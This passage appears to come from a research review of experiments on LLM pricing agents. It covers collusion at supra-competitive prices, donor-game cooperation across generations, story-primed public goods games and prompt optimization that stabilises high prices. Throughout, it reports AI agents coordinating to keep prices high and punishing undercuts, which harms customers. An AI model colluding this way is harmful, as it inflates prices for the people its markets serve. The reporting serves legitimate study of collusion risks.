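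Many of the other agents seemed to follow fixed rules. Several changed their relative prices when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, although this shouldn't matter to a seller maximising profit. The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their behaviour. Some open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. In a separate trading game, Qwen3-8B agents that could send messages mostly proposed acting together, yet none of them punished a trader that defected. A group of agents could therefore share the idea of solidarity without having a working cartel.

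The clearest example comes from small models that Tran and Yu trained through trial and error. Some learned against a rival that always copied their last price, and others against one that kept undercutting them. When agents from each group later played against copies of themselves, both groups charged twice their costs, a round number just above the monopoly price. They earned almost identical profits, about one and a half times the competitive level.

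The difference between the two groups showed only when a price cut was forced. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% cut, so undercutting them was profitable. In the main run with the undercutting rival, agents matched the cut, so the cut lost money. This enforcement was fragile and appeared in only four of nine training runs. Both groups shared the "twice cost" price, but sharing it did not by itself lead agents to protect it by punishing price cuts.

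Keppo and colleagues argue for looking at prices alone, because customers pay too much whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy and for judging whether a convention would last. If nobody defends a high price, the first seller to try a lower one can undercut it.

### Cooperation across generations

Agents may also inherit ways of cooperating. Vallinder and Hughes studied this in a donor game with 12 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. The two never met again, so any return had to come from other agents that learned of the gift. Each giver saw what the recipient had done in its last turn as a donor, along with up to two earlier donations in the same chain.

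After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Effect of letting agents pay to punish others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | Average resources increased |
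| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several rises followed by collapses | Average resources fell, as agents punished too often |
| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in all five runs | Little change |

Early generosity may have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society's initial generosity needs to be above some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

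It is also unclear whether selection or attraction caused the changes. Generous agents may have been more likely to survive, but new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have rewritten the strategies to fit its own bias.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Its agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems, and the model rewrote the instructions of successful agents to create new ones. In a comparison group, the researchers removed agents at random, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting. Accuracy in that group rose from 38% to 67%, although this could be chance. In a market that charged agents for the length of their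 answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Shorter answers cost less but were also less accurate. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, and the agents didn't know the payment rule. A market might similarly favour instructions that happen to keep prices high, even if no agent plans to collude, but the experiment didn't test this.

Cooperation in the donor game isn't collusion, because nobody outside the group loses anything when agents give. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that the same ability to cooperate could help agents working for different firms manipulate prices. A version of the game in which an outsider lost resources whenever the agents cooperated would show whether models distinguish collusion from harmless cooperation.

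### The missing link between a story and a cartel

*The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether stories affect cooperation. Groups of four Llama 3.1 agents each received ten tokens a round and could put some into a shared pool. The pool grew by half, and each agent received an equal share. Each token contributed therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the agent who contributed it.

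Before the game, each agent read a story and was told that this bedtime story influenced its behaviour. Agents contributed more when they all had the same story about teamwork than when they had a nonsensical one or an instruction to maximise their own reward. When agents received different stories at random, those told to maximise their own reward earned the most and those with teamwork stories earned less, so a cooperative story was an advantage only if the others had a similar one.

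These results support the idea that a shared story can help a group cooperate. But Großmann and colleagues chose the stories and told the agents to be influenced by them, so the experiment did not test whether such a story would spread. Cooperation in the game also did not harm anyone outside the group.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tests something closer to a shared market norm. Two competing sellers received the same written guidance, which another model revised after each set of markets using the records. Over three revisions, the guidance came to include conventions such as keeping a steady price difference and avoiding ties. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share under a monopoly. Total profit didn't change significantly, so the guidance seems to have steadied prices that were already high.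 Both sellers had the same guidance because Tian set up the experiment that way.

Separate experiments provide some evidence for each step by which an idea could lead to collusion. Ideas can pass between agents, a sentence in an agent's notes can raise the price it charges, and shared guidance can steady rivals' prices. To connect these steps, a study would have to follow one idea from its first appearance to a group of competitors, then show that they used it to keep prices high and punish undercutting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that most evidence on agents' conduct in markets comes from simulations, and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

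### Why it may be difficult in practice

Real competitors differ in ways that most of these experiments leave out. Keppo and colleagues tested several of these differences using agents based on a DeepSeek reasoning model, with ten runs of each combination.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
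| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened coordination, as the pricing game predicts. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one followed. The two models were closely related, so the result may not apply to models from different companies. Prices were highest with three sellers rather than two, which the simple theory doesn't explain.

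Giving agents different instructions only partly protects against collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the warning about profitability and the other the reminder about undercutting, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the warning charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and its rival earned more. A seller therefore has a reason to choose instructions that exploit a more cooperative competitor, which could gradually bring high prices down.

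Agents also seem to have had little influence on one another on Moltbook, and a pricing norm would need stronger influence to spread. It would have to reach agents that work for rival firms, last in their notes or instructions, and override what their owners had asked for. As in the naming game, how easily a new norm takes over could depend on the model, so a pricing norm might take hold in one market and fail in another.

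However, agents might not need to pass a norm to each other to collude. Copies of one model may independently choose the same round number, and several shops could install the same pricing instructions from a public library. Fish and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised chatbots, including some for pricing. Collusion seems more likely to arise this way than through a story that spreads from agent to agent, because firms need only buy similar products.

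An experiment could test whether running on the same model is enough for agents to collude or whether shared stories and conventions also matter. Researchers would have several isolated groups of agents, all running on the same model, discuss how to run a shop and save notes from their discussions. They would then pair the agents as competitors, some with a member of their own group and some with a member of another. If the shared model were enough to keep prices high, both kinds of pair should keep them equally high. If a group's own stories and conventions mattered, pairs from the same group should hold higher prices and respond more consistently when the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other.
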